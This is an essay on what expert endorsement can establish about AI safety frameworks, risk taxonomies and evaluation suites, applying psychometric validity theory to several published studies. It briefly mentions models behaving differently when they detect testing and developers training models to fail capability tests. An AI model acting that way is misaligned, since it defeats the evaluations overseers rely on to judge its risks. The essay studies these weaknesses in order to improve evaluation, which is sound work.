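# What expert endorsement can and cannot establish about AI risk frameworks

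## What expert panels are asked to approve, and the kinds of validity

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies for keeping those systems from causing severe harm. Academic groups publish lists of the ways AI could go wrong, and testers write exams to find out whether a model is dangerous. There is little direct evidence that any of these works, partly because the worst harms are rare or have not happened. Much of people's confidence in them rests on expert endorsement, meaning a recorded favourable judgement by people chosen for their expertise, such as a grade, a consensus vote or a signature on a report.

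Psychologists and educational researchers have faced a similar problem for about a century. An intelligence test or a licensing exam can look sensible to every specialist who reads it and still measure the wrong thing. Validity theory, the study of when a measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it, grew out of that problem. Its terms can describe what a given endorsement is evidence of.

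### Frameworks, taxonomies and evaluation suites

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out a ladder of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed the company to having stronger safeguards in place before it went ahead with models that had greater dangerous capabilities. The claim that such a framework works means that following it causes risk to stay within the stated limit. For that to happen, staff have to run the right tests, read the results correctly and act on them when a launch is at stake, and the safeguards have to hold. Whether the limit is strict enough is a separate question.

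A risk taxonomy classifies the ways AI can cause harm. For example, the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain, sorts published descriptions of AI risks into seven domains, including misinformation and malicious use. A taxonomy does not make forecasts, so it works if it covers the risks and separates them usefully. A newly reported kind of harm should fit into one of its categories, and two people classifying the same incident should choose the same category. The categories should also be useful for making decisions, since even a complete and consistent taxonomy can group together risks that need different remedies.

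An evaluation suite is a set of tests whose scores are used to judge what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. One example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and elsewhere released in 2024. It has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The answers matter only as a proxy for what a model can do. A suite works if its scores rise and fall with a real capability or tendency in the models.

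### What the experts answer

Endorsement comes in several forms, and in each of them the experts answer a narrower question than "does it work?"

| Form of endorsement | What the experts do | The question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel grade | Read documents about a company and mark them against a list of criteria | How does this company's stated practice compare with what I think good practice is? |
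| Delphi consensus | Rate statements or categories over several rounds, seeing one another's anonymous answers in between | Do I find this item important or correct, now that I know what the others think? |
| Item review | Go through a test question by question | Is this question accurate, clear and relevant to the subject? |
| Validation interview | Discuss a draft with the people who made it | Does this make sense to me, and could I use it? |
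| Formal sign-off | Read a file of evidence and approve or refuse a step | Am I willing to let this go ahead on what I have in front of me? |

An expert can answer any of these questions honestly and well without knowing whether the policy or test under review works. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has a panel grade AI companies on their safety practices. A grader on that panel may judge a written policy very well but be unable to see how the company behaves in the week before a launch. An item reviewer can finish before any model has taken the test, in which case the review cannot contain information about what the scores mean. Sign-off is the closest to a judgement about outcomes, because the person who signs may have test results. But that person is deciding under a deadline, and "willing to proceed" combines a judgement about the evidence with a judgement about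 how much risk is tolerable.

### One test and several ways to check it

Testing specialists disagree about what "validity" covers. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, describe a standoff between scholars at one end who confine the word to whether a test measures what it purports to measure, and scholars at the other who extend it to whether the whole policy of using the test is defensible, including its social consequences. Readers therefore learn little from hearing only that an instrument has been "validated". The older names for particular kinds of validity are still the most convenient way to find out what was checked, even though Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later absorbed them into more unified theories.

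In a hypothetical evaluation, a team wants to know whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen. The team writes 100 questions on laboratory virology, gives them to the model and reports the percentage it gets right. That percentage is only a sign of "dangerous biological capability", which is a construct, an unobserved quality that the measurement is meant to capture.

**Reliability** is the consistency of results across raters, occasions or items. If the answers are free text, the team can have two virologists mark them separately and compare the marks. Raw agreement overstates reliability, because two people who each pass 90 per cent of answers at random will agree on 82 per cent of them. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which correct for agreement expected by chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation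 of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found that 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so this share does not estimate the rate across the field.

High reliability would not make the pathogen test valid. If the answer key contains mistakes, every grader who follows it will repeat them, and the graders will agree perfectly. In a 1928 glossary of testing terms quoted by Newton and Shaw, C. W. Odell noted that a test can be entirely reliable without being valid. Caban cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks, in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline-booking tasks. A scoring rule that gave this result on every run would be reliable but not valid.

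**Face validity** is the degree to which an instrument looks suitable to the people who inspect it. The pathogen test would probably have high face validity, because its questions name viruses and laboratory equipment, and a minister or biologist skimming them would see a serious test on an alarming subject.

**Content validity** is the degree to which an instrument's parts are relevant to its subject and cover it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes establishing it by defining the universe of possible items and then sampling from it systematically. For the pathogen test, the universe would be everything a novice has to get right, including hands-on technique and the ability to notice that a step has failed. One hundred questions drawn from textbook theory would all be relevant but would miss most of that universe, so the test would have poor content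 validity even though it looked appropriate.

Real benchmark suites have gaps of this kind. Caban reports an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. Nearly 93 per cent of the relevant coverage was on two topics, the tendency to state falsehoods and the reliability of performance. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

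Expert review is the normal way to check content, but measurement scholars have long doubted that it is enough on its own. Lauwaert collects their objections in *On Validity* (2023), a history of the concept in language testing. Kane thought such evidence tends to be subjective and biased towards confirmation. Messick denied that it counts as validity at all, because it concerns the questions and not how people perform on them.

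Studies of **concurrent validity** and **predictive validity** check an instrument's results against a criterion, which is an outcome observed separately from the instrument. For Cronbach and Meehl, a study concerns concurrent validity if the investigator obtains the criterion at about the same time as the score, and predictive validity if the criterion comes later. They note that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may care a great deal about something that the block test predicts.

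For the pathogen test, a concurrent study might give a dozen models the 100 questions and, in the same month, have novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with each model's help. It would then check whether the higher-scoring models helped more. A predictive study would record the scores now and compare them with a later outcome, such as how novices fare in laboratory trials next year. The test could pass the first study and fail the second if, for example, the questions leaked onto the internet and later models memorized the answers. Scores would then keep rising while the help novices received stayed the same.

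The criterion is also a problem, because the outcome that matters most here is a real attack, which nobody will stage and which is too rare to correlate with anything. The team therefore has to use a substitute, such as success with a harmless procedure. Showing that this is evidence of success with a dangerous procedure requires a further criterion. Lauwaert lists this regress among the standard objections to validating a test against a criterion, along with the practical objection that when the two agree only weakly, it is unclear which one is at fault.

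**Construct validity** is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl say investigators must examine it whenever they accept no criterion or universe of content as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. Dangerous biological capability fits that description fairly well. Investigators examine construct validity by asking what else could produce the scores and looking for results that distinguish between the explanations.

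Their worked example is a hypothetical Test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Scores on X also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety reading. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. Confidence in the anxiety reading comes from the whole pattern of correlations, including the negligible ones, rather than from any single figure.

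The obvious rival explanation for a high score on the pathogen test is general skill at exams. If the models that do best on it also do best on a law exam, and in the same order, the team has learned little about the models' grasp of biology. Models may also have memorized the answers, which the team can check by rewording the questions without changing their substance and seeing whether scores fall. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named the two kinds of evidence used in this reasoning. Convergent evidence shows that measures of the same construct correlate, and discriminant evidence shows that measures of different constructs diverge. Lauwaert reports that Messick thought discriminant evidence was stronger because it can rule out a rival explanation.

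### Looking right and being right

An instrument has face validity when it looks right to the people judging it. The history of measurement gives, at best, mixed support for treating this as even weak evidence that the instrument is right. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. A column of mercury has no obvious resemblance to heat, but people took it seriously because its expansion roughly matched what they felt by touch. They then found that different observers read it alike and that melting points measured with it were nearly constant, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. By that time the human sense of temperature, the original criterion, looked like the poorer instrument. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar change with early intelligence tests, which psychologists first valued because the scores agreed with schoolteachers' opinions and later trusted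 over those opinions. On this account, expert judgement may be a good place to start validating an instrument and still lose its authority as better evidence comes in.

Conversely, a test that everyone likes can fail. *Face Validity* (Popham, 1990), an essay on the testing of American schoolteachers, describes a state that asked candidates for promotion to assemble a portfolio of their lesson plans, exercises and classroom tests. Outsiders found this far more sensible than multiple choice. Then the teachers' union pressed officials into publishing the detailed scoring criteria, and candidates built their portfolios to match, with model answers to copy. The portfolios looked as authentic as before, but nearly everyone got top marks, so the marks no longer showed who could produce good teaching materials. In another state, observers judged new teachers in their own classrooms on dates announced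 well ahead, and saw heavily rehearsed lessons. A panel inspecting the instrument would not have seen either failure. AI evaluation suites can fail in the same two ways, since a developer may train a model on material close to the test, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

Part of the confusion comes from the term itself. In 1947 the psychologist Charles Mosier found that people used "face validity" in incompatible ways. In one use, it means only that a test appears practical, pertinent and related to its purpose. In another, it means that the test needs no further checking because it seems valid to the people who made it and the people who take it. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone which meaning is intended. Mosier wanted the term "banished to outer darkness". In a passage that Newfields (2002) reproduces in *Challenging the notion of face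 validity*, he called the idea dangerous because it comforts people who lack the time, resources or competence to establish validity any other way. The American Psychological Association came to hold much the same view, and in 1974 declared that face validity was not an acceptable basis for drawing inferences from scores.

Face validity has had defenders, though on modest grounds. Anne Anastasi, who wrote a standard textbook on testing, held that people cooperate better with a test that looks relevant to them. Raymond Cattell allowed it a role in diplomacy. *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) proposed a four-part definition and offered data suggesting that researchers can measure face validity reliably. These points seem right, and they matter for AI because a regulator is unlikely to act on a test that looks absurd, however well it predicts. Popham more bluntly called face validity a political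 consideration more than a psychometric one.

### A panel result under its proper name

One study of an AI assessment framework uses the term "face validity" correctly, at least at first. The framework, MAS-AI (Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence), helps hospitals decide whether to invest in an AI tool. A Danish-led group published it in 2022, originally for medical imaging. Its nine domains include safety, ethics, law, economics and clinical effects. In *Validity and transferability of Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fasterholdt, Schrøder and colleagues examined whether people outside the original group thought these were the right things to consider. They held four workshops with 95 participants (27 in Denmark, 33 in Canada and 35 in Italy), who rated the importance of each domain and its topics from 0 (not important) to 3 (highly important).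 A domain passed if at least 70 per cent of a country's participants gave it a 2 or a 3. All nine domains passed in all three countries, and the abstract reports that the workshops confirmed the model's face validity.

That is the correct name for it, because the participants judged whether the contents looked important. Nobody compared hospitals that used MAS-AI with hospitals that did not, or checked whether tools that did well under it helped patients. The ratings are also partial evidence of content validity, since they bear on whether the parts are relevant, but they cannot show whether the parts cover the subject, because nobody can rate a topic that is missing from the form. The questionnaire had open fields for comments on gaps. Fasterholdt and colleagues say that the comments point to several needed refinements, but they left the analysis for a later paper.

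Even as a finding about appearances, the result is weaker than "confirmed" suggests. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient and opened each workshop with a presentation of the model. They ran only one round, so participants never revised their answers in light of other people's, and the researchers concede that the exercise could be called a validation survey instead of a Delphi study. The Italian participants did not rate the domains themselves, so the researchers averaged the ratings of the topics within each domain. By this method the legal domain narrowly passed in Italy at 71 per cent, with its three topics at 71, 63 and 80. Fasterholdt and colleagues suspect that the many engineers in the Italian group undervalued law and ethics, but they could not check because they had not recorded which kind of participant gave which answers.

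The high pass rate is a problem too. Only five of the 114 results (38 topics in each of three countries) fell short, all of them in Italy. Health professionals are unlikely to vote that safety or privacy is unimportant. The paper notes that Delphi studies of two comparable frameworks gave similar results and takes this as a sign that all three are "quite valid", but it also acknowledges that the method may not be sensitive enough to detect problems with the chosen domains. The second reading deserves more weight than it gets, because if nearly any reasonable list would pass, passing does little to distinguish a good list from a mediocre one.

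The paper's conclusion drops the qualifier from "validity" and states that the study "confirmed the validity of the MAS-AI domains". The introduction had defined validity as the extent to which a study accurately measures or assesses what it claims to. A hospital manager who read only those two passages would believe that someone had tested whether MAS-AI accurately assesses the value of AI tools, but the researchers had collected 95 people's opinions of its list of domains.

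## The steps from "experts approve it" to "it works"

The MAS-AI paper shifts from "face validity" to "validity", which is easy to miss because both claims are about the same list of domains. But getting from the first claim to the second requires several separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next. Validity theorists have spent decades developing ways to write out such claims so that people can check them one at a time.

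### From types of validity to a single argument

In 1955 construct validity was the newest of four types of validation, and Cronbach and Meehl did not rank it above the others. But their paper contained the idea that later ended the division into types. They pointed out that a single test can support many inferences, some of which may be good and others bad. They wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, nobody can say whether a safety framework is valid until the person asking says what they want to conclude from it.

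Cronbach and Meehl also argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. To support a respectable inference, the network has to produce predictions that could fail. One of their examples is a personality questionnaire scale that psychologists had derived from hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and pupils who later dropped out of high school. A short definition covering all three groups is hard to write, but clinicians who knew the scale would have guessed each result, and such varied successes support their reading of it. Cronbach and Meehl did not accept a persuasive story that predicts nothing as validation, and called it "rationalization".

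Cronbach and Meehl made a point about personality tests that applies almost directly to expert panels. Some psychologists wanted to validate a test as a whole by having judges match its results to the people who had produced them. Cronbach and Meehl observed that high consistency between the judges would show that they were all using the same theory, but the judges would also have to get the matches right to show that the theory was dependable. A panel that reaches consensus on a safety framework has shown consistency, but it usually has no equivalent of the matching task to test whether the shared theory is dependable.

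Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, turned these ideas into a unified theory in 1989. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates the theory, defining validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. The older types of validity become kinds of evidence for this one judgement. Messick used the word "score" broadly, to include ratings of objects and institutions, so the theory covers a panel's grade for a company as well as a pupil's mark in algebra.

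On this account, any score can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up something that does not belong to it. A grade that a panel bases on published policies leaves out what staff do in private, and it may reward a company for employing good writers.

Messick sorted the evidence into six aspects, and a panel can judge some of them much better than others. It is best suited to the *content* aspect, which is content validity plus the technical quality of the items. Experts can also help with the *structural* aspect, which concerns whether the scoring rule suits the thing being scored. For example, they might object that an average lets a company's excellent incident reporting cancel out the lack of any plan for halting a launch. The *consequential* aspect covers the value judgements built into a score and the effects of using it. Experts can predict side effects, and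 Messick welcomed such predictions because they help investigators decide where to look, but investigators must still check whether those effects occur.

The remaining aspects call for data from the instrument in use. The *substantive* aspect concerns whether people actually use the process a task is meant to draw on. Messick asked for evidence of this beyond professional judgement, such as recordings of people thinking aloud as they work. The equivalent for a safety framework would be to watch whether staff reason from a test result to a launch decision, or make the decision first and fill in the form afterwards. *Generalizability* evidence shows whether results hold across tasks, settings, occasions and raters. *External* evidence shows whether scores relate to other measures and to outcomes as the theory predicts. Experts may have informed expectations about all of this, but a study would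 still need to test them.

Messick held that validity does not require any single form of evidence, so the theory is less demanding than the list of six suggests. When a study against a criterion is impossible, for instance because the sample is too small, investigators can rely more on the other forms, provided that convergent and discriminant evidence supports the meaning of the score. This is probably the best defence for a framework aimed at a catastrophe that has never happened, because it excuses the lack of outcome data. But it does not help a framework supported only by expert approval, because approval is evidence of little beyond the framework's content.

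### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick left practitioners with a lot to do and no obvious place to start. Michael Kane, also of the Educational Testing Service, proposed in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that anyone who relies on a score should first write out the argument from the observed performance to the conclusion, including every assumption. Validation then means checking whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* (2022), an essay on the Center for Assessment's website, describes this as the part of modern validity theory that has helped practice most.

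The argument usually has four inferences. In the pathogen test from the previous section, *scoring* goes from the model's answers to a mark. *Generalisation* goes from that mark to the mark the model would get on all questions of the same kind. *Extrapolation* goes from test performance to how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory, and *decision* goes from that estimate to releasing the model or holding it back. Careful marking and plenty of questions would support the first two inferences but not the third.

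For the last inference, Kane added that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily refute the interpretation. For example, a test could measure biological capability very well and still be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, perhaps because developers would start training models to fail it.

Messick noticed that an argument built by this procedure omits whatever its author failed to think of. Kane had illustrated the procedure with a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and had examined seven assumptions. None of them dealt with the scoring rule, which let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Writing the argument down at least makes it easier for critics to find such omissions.

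Researchers have recently brought this method to machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write its basic form as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the intended inference. They set out four steps: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it would be valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Their simplest case goes from a model's error on a set of test data to its expected error on new data from the same source. That needs test data that are independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution and numerous enough. These conditions do not establish that a model which sorts the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, is good at classifying images in general. For that, researchers need further assumptions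 and further evidence.

The Fragile Families Challenge shows that a clear result can have more than one explanation. The models all did badly at predicting how young people's lives would turn out, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are simply unpredictable. But a sample that was too small, or data that lacked an important variable, would have produced the same bad scores.

For expert endorsement, M is a panel's approval of a framework, and I is the conclusion that deployment under the framework is acceptably safe. Kane's four inferences can organize the assumptions between M and I, with extrapolation split into three because it involves the most of them.

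| Link | What has to be true | Evidence it needs | Does approval supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the material to a recorded approval | Panel members read enough, understood it and applied the stated criteria | The documents they saw, the marking guide, written reasons and dissents | Partly. The vote is on record, but the reasoning may not be |
| Generalisation: from this panel to other qualified experts | A different panel would also approve | A second panel working independently | Barely. The spread of votes gives a hint |
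| Extrapolation to design: from an approved text to a sound plan | The plan covers the right risks and calls for action early enough | Experience of similar plans under real conditions | It supplies informed opinion, untested |
| Extrapolation to conduct: from the plan to what staff do | Staff run the tests and respect the limits when a launch is at stake | Internal records, inspections, staff interviews | No, unless the panel had access to the company |
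| Extrapolation to risk: from conduct to the chance of harm | The tests detect dangerous capabilities and the safeguards withstand attack | Validated tests, attempts to break the safeguards, incident data | No |
| Decision: from the chance of harm to "acceptably safe" | The remaining risk is within a limit that someone had the authority to set | A risk estimate, a stated limit, a comparison with waiting or not deploying | No. A sign-off shows willingness to proceed, which is a different thing |

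Expert approval gives the most support to the steps at the top of the table, but the conclusion depends just as much on the steps at the bottom. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) quotes Kane's statement that a "chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", which means that extra support for one step cannot make up for a gap in another.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each of the six links has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones above it hold. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If the panel's work were so thorough that it made the first two links certain, the figure would rise to 0.9⁴, about 66 per cent. Adding more experts or better marking guides could not take it any higher, because the remaining doubt is about the company, the tests and the safeguards. (The other 34 per cent is not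 the probability of a disaster. A deployment can be safe for reasons that have nothing to do with the framework, such as the model being too weak to do much damage. When a link fails, the approval stops being a reason to believe in safety, and the question is open again.)

Reynolds points out that the argument can fail even when each link has good evidence, because the pieces of evidence can be about different things. The table does not show this problem. For example, firms selling legal research software advertised some tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) based on how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries. Reynolds recommends checking that the studies supporting adjacent links match in their object, population, conditions, outcome and period.

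The same mismatch could easily arise with a safety framework. A panel might read the March version of a policy while the company's testers examine the model on its own. The company might then launch a product that lets the model browse the web and run code, under the June version of the policy. All the reports could be accurate and still not justify the launch.

### Two pilots and six interviews

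*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for following these steps because it describes its evidence in detail. The paper introduces a procedure for outsiders to assess any organisation's AI system, from the first idea through to monitoring after launch. Assessors work out who was responsible for what, interview those people and collect documents. They then rate each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcome, and write a report with an overall grade.

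The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Each saw a ten-minute presentation of the framework and then discussed whether it had major gaps and how usable and effective it was likely to be. According to the abstract, the findings are early evidence that the framework is "sound and comprehensive", usable in different organisations and effective at identifying issues.

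The scoring link connects what the experts saw to the verdict "sound". Ten minutes is enough to judge an outline but hardly enough to judge a full interview protocol and a rating matrix that covers every stage of a system's life, so the verdict probably applies to the outline. The paper introduces its tests of the framework as a way to "verify its soundness", but the corresponding finding is that participants *perceived* the framework as comprehensive.

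The generalisation step is weaker. The researchers found the experts through their own professional networks, industry organisations and referrals, which they acknowledge limits how far the findings generalise. Three of the six had worked in financial services and two were lawyers in the car industry. The experts also disagreed about how reliable assessors would be, which matters for any grading scheme. Two did not think assessors would be prone to error, while three thought errors could arise, for example from inconsistent judgement. Having two assessors grade the same system separately would have helped settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison. One expert thought the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI systems, the kind that frontier safety frameworks govern.

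The pilots support extrapolation better than the interviews could, because they turned up real problems. An employee described business leaders' "aggressiveness" to show that they were doing something with AI, and a user of the housing tool had no way to find out what effect it was having. But it is unclear how much the framework helped to uncover these problems. The firm had already decommissioned the document tool, so the interviewees knew how it had turned out. The researchers also drew on their interviews about that tool in designing the rating matrix, so only the housing pilot tried the matrix on a case that hadn't informed its design. They did not compare the procedure with an ordinary conversation about what went wrong, and they grant that one-off assessments may surface similar issues.

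A larger gap comes at a later step, between good process and good results. The framework rates both process and outcomes, but the pilots gathered no outcome information, such as the data used or the models' recorded performance. To connect the two, Kim and colleagues rely on the "widely accepted premise" that design and governance shape how a system later behaves. The premise is plausible, but wide acceptance is another form of expert endorsement, and this is the step that most needs independent support.

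The paper has no evidence for the decision link and does not claim any. No organisation chose to deploy or withhold anything because of a grade. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their evidence exploratory and say that truly testing effectiveness would take a randomized study over several years, in which organisations acted on the recommendations and researchers checked whether their systems improved. They also cite a review in which about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came with no evidence of usability or effectiveness, so their paper is better supported than most. Kane's approach allows for this kind of work too. According to the Center for Assessment's essay, evaluators may reasonably gather supporting evidence early in a programme, before they turn to harder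 tests.

The evidence does not show that the approach is "effective" by the paper's own definition, which is the extent to which a causal relationship can be established between using an approach and its desired effects. Six expert opinions about likely effects cannot establish that relationship, and neither can two retrospective pilots without a comparison. The paper could accurately have reported that experts expect the approach to be useful and that it revealed problems in two organisations, and this would still have been worth publishing.

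### A model published with its gaps marked

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026), from a group at the Indian company Algen.AI, presents a scheme that places a released version of an AI agent on one of eight levels, from zero to seven stripes. The scheme checks 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real consequences wait for a person's approval. Language models rate each capability from 0 to 3 based on the agent's files, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level. A separate scale rates the quality of the evidence, from documentation (lowest) to independent testing (highest).

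The scheme also deals with the scoring problem that Messick saw in Kane's placement test. Certain weaknesses cap an agent's level regardless of its other strengths, so good documentation cannot make up for running generated code without isolating it.

Naik and colleagues report what evidence they have for each of Kane's four inferences, and they claim it only for parts of scoring and generalisation. For the decision inference, they list the evidence as "None" and mark the user study that would test it as "not planned". They say the levels are not intended for uses such as accepting an agent for deployment, certifying it, ranking it publicly or predicting incidents, and that no validity evidence supports any of these uses.

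The work on generalisation shows that a reliability study can find problems that expert approval cannot. The researchers applied the scheme to 30 public agents. When new judges rated the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. Another comparison covered 22 agents, most of which had a different selection of files as well as different judges, and only 11 levels matched. For 12 of the 30 agents, the scheme could not settle on a level because the judges had not seen the files they needed. A panel of experts might well have admired the list of 40 capabilities, but reading it would not have shown them how much the choice of files could matter.

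AgentStripes acknowledges the large gaps in its evidence. The researchers set the weights and thresholds by their own judgement, revised the rules after seeing results, and used no human raters. No independent expert panel has reviewed the list of capabilities, and this review is the first validity study they recommend. That seems the right job for a panel, since experts can judge relevance and coverage by reading. Other parts of the argument come with tests that the scheme could fail. One hypothesis is that the violation rate under attack will be at least ten percentage points higher for agents capped for safety weaknesses than for uncapped agents with similar scores.

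Another of the hypotheses would check the levels against an independent judgement of how risky each agent is, which makes expert opinion the criterion again. Cronbach and Meehl warned about this by imagining a test of "compulsive rigidity" validated against a psychiatrist's ratings. They then supposed that the psychiatrist had called one easy-going patient rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter. The patient's test answers might be as good a sample of rigidity as that behaviour. If the test and the ratings agreed, it would be sensible to conclude that they shared some common factor, without giving either authority over the other.

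Naik and colleagues describe an AI evaluation with this structure, CLEAR, which combines an agent's cost, speed, reliability and other qualities into one score. That score correlated at 0.83 with readiness ratings from 15 people who lead deployments in companies, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.41. CLEAR therefore captures what deployment leads mean by "ready" much better than accuracy does. These correlations don't show whether the agents the leads considered ready went on to behave well.

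### Validity as a fact about the world

For Messick and Kane, validity depends on how well the available evidence supports a conclusion. A rival school thinks this confuses being valid with having good grounds for believing something valid. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's results. Their earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, defines a test as valid if and only if it is true that its scores measure the attribute.

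A thermometer is valid under this definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. It would have been valid even before anyone had a theory of heat. An instrument could also be invalid despite the support of all the evidence and every expert of its day. Approval therefore cannot make an instrument valid under this definition. At most, it is a sign that the causal relation might exist.

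The definition raises two questions about a panel that grades safety frameworks. The first is whether "quality of a safety framework" is a single attribute or a label for several things that vary separately, such as the strictness of the limits and the independence of the people who enforce them. The second is whether the grades depend on quality. They could also depend on length, polish and the company's reputation, and the panel's members might be unable to tell.

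To address the second question, researchers could prepare two versions of a policy that read equally well, remove a critical safeguard from one, and send them to different panels without the company's name. If both versions received the same grades, the missing safeguard had no influence on the grades. Consensus within each panel would not reveal this, since experts who are all swayed by good prose would also agree.

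The causal account also has trouble with "acceptably safe", which is partly a verdict about how much risk to tolerate. It is hard to see such a verdict as an attribute that exists in the world and causes scores. On a strict version of the account, a panel voting on acceptability is not measuring anything. That may be correct, but it offers little help to a regulator who has to decide what to do with the vote. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two schools as complementary, with the causal account describing what validity is and the argument-based account describing how people find out whether it is present. This seems the most useful reading for safety frameworks because it keeps the causal question while accepting that investigators can address it only through argument and evidence.

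### Keeping meaning apart from use

Gregory Cizek, an educational measurement specialist, has a different objection to Messick. Messick's unified theory asks for one overall judgement on what a score means and whether people should act on it. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that these two questions need different evidence and that nobody can merge the answers. As proof, he points out that no one has ever produced an integrated judgement of the kind Messick described.

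Cizek gives the example of a biology exam at the end of a high school course. Strong evidence that the exam covers the syllabus supports reading the score as knowledge of biology, but it does not show that a school should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. Evidence that the diploma rule keeps more pupils in school would be relevant to that policy, though it would not show whether the exam matches the syllabus. Cizek considers a valid interpretation of the score necessary to justify using it, but never sufficient. To justify a use, he would turn to programme evaluation methods, such as assessing needs, comparing costs with benefits and identifying everyone the decision affects.

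Lorrie Shepard (2016) disagrees, arguing that the intended purpose always shapes a test's design, so researchers should organise validation around particular uses. The Center for Assessment's essay agrees with her and calls for the profession to stop debating whether consequences belong in validity. The example of a dangerous-capability test partly supports Shepard. A test meant to trigger a halt has to be sensitive near the danger line, and its designers cannot choose the questions without knowing that. Once the test exists, however, Cizek's distinction is a practical way to find out what a panel has endorsed.

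A formal sign-off combines two judgements, and only one rests on expertise. Training in biology qualifies someone to say how much help a model gives novices, but it gives them no special authority to say whether the benefits are worth the risk. People who would bear the risk have at least as much of a stake in that question. On Cizek's account, even a perfectly accurate reading of the tests would not justify a release, because someone must still weigh the costs, the alternatives and the interests of those affected. Panels could keep the two judgements apart by recording separate votes on what the evidence shows about the model and on whether to release it.

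## How much evidence agreement among experts provides

A panel's vote on what the evidence shows is itself a piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how the panel would have voted on a bad framework. If experts approve working and failing frameworks equally often, their approval carries no information. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact:

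posterior odds = prior odds × P(approve | works) / P(approve | fails)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3. The prior odds are those before the approval, and the posterior odds are those after it. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the approval if the framework works divided by its probability if the framework fails.

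### One approval and seven

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI safety frameworks approve ones that work or ones that fail. An outsider initially gives a framework a 25 per cent chance of working. Experts approve 90 per cent of frameworks that work and 60 per cent of those that fail, since a failing framework can still read well. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. One approval therefore moves the odds that the framework works from 1:3 to 1:2, which raises the probability from 25 to 33 per cent.

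If seven experts approve independently, the outsider multiplies the odds by 1.5 seven times, or by about 17 in total, and the probability rises to about 85 per cent. Together, the seven weak pieces of evidence become strong evidence, but the whole gain depends on the experts having judged independently.

Experts' votes are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the framework works, one expert's vote does not help predict another's. Independent experts may still agree often because each is usually right, and such agreement does not make their opinions redundant. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time.

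The formula also limits how much evidence a lenient reviewer's approval can provide. P(approve | works) cannot be more than 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot be more than 1 / P(approve | fails). If reviewers approve 60 per cent of the frameworks that fail, the ratio is at most 1.67, even if they approve every framework that works.

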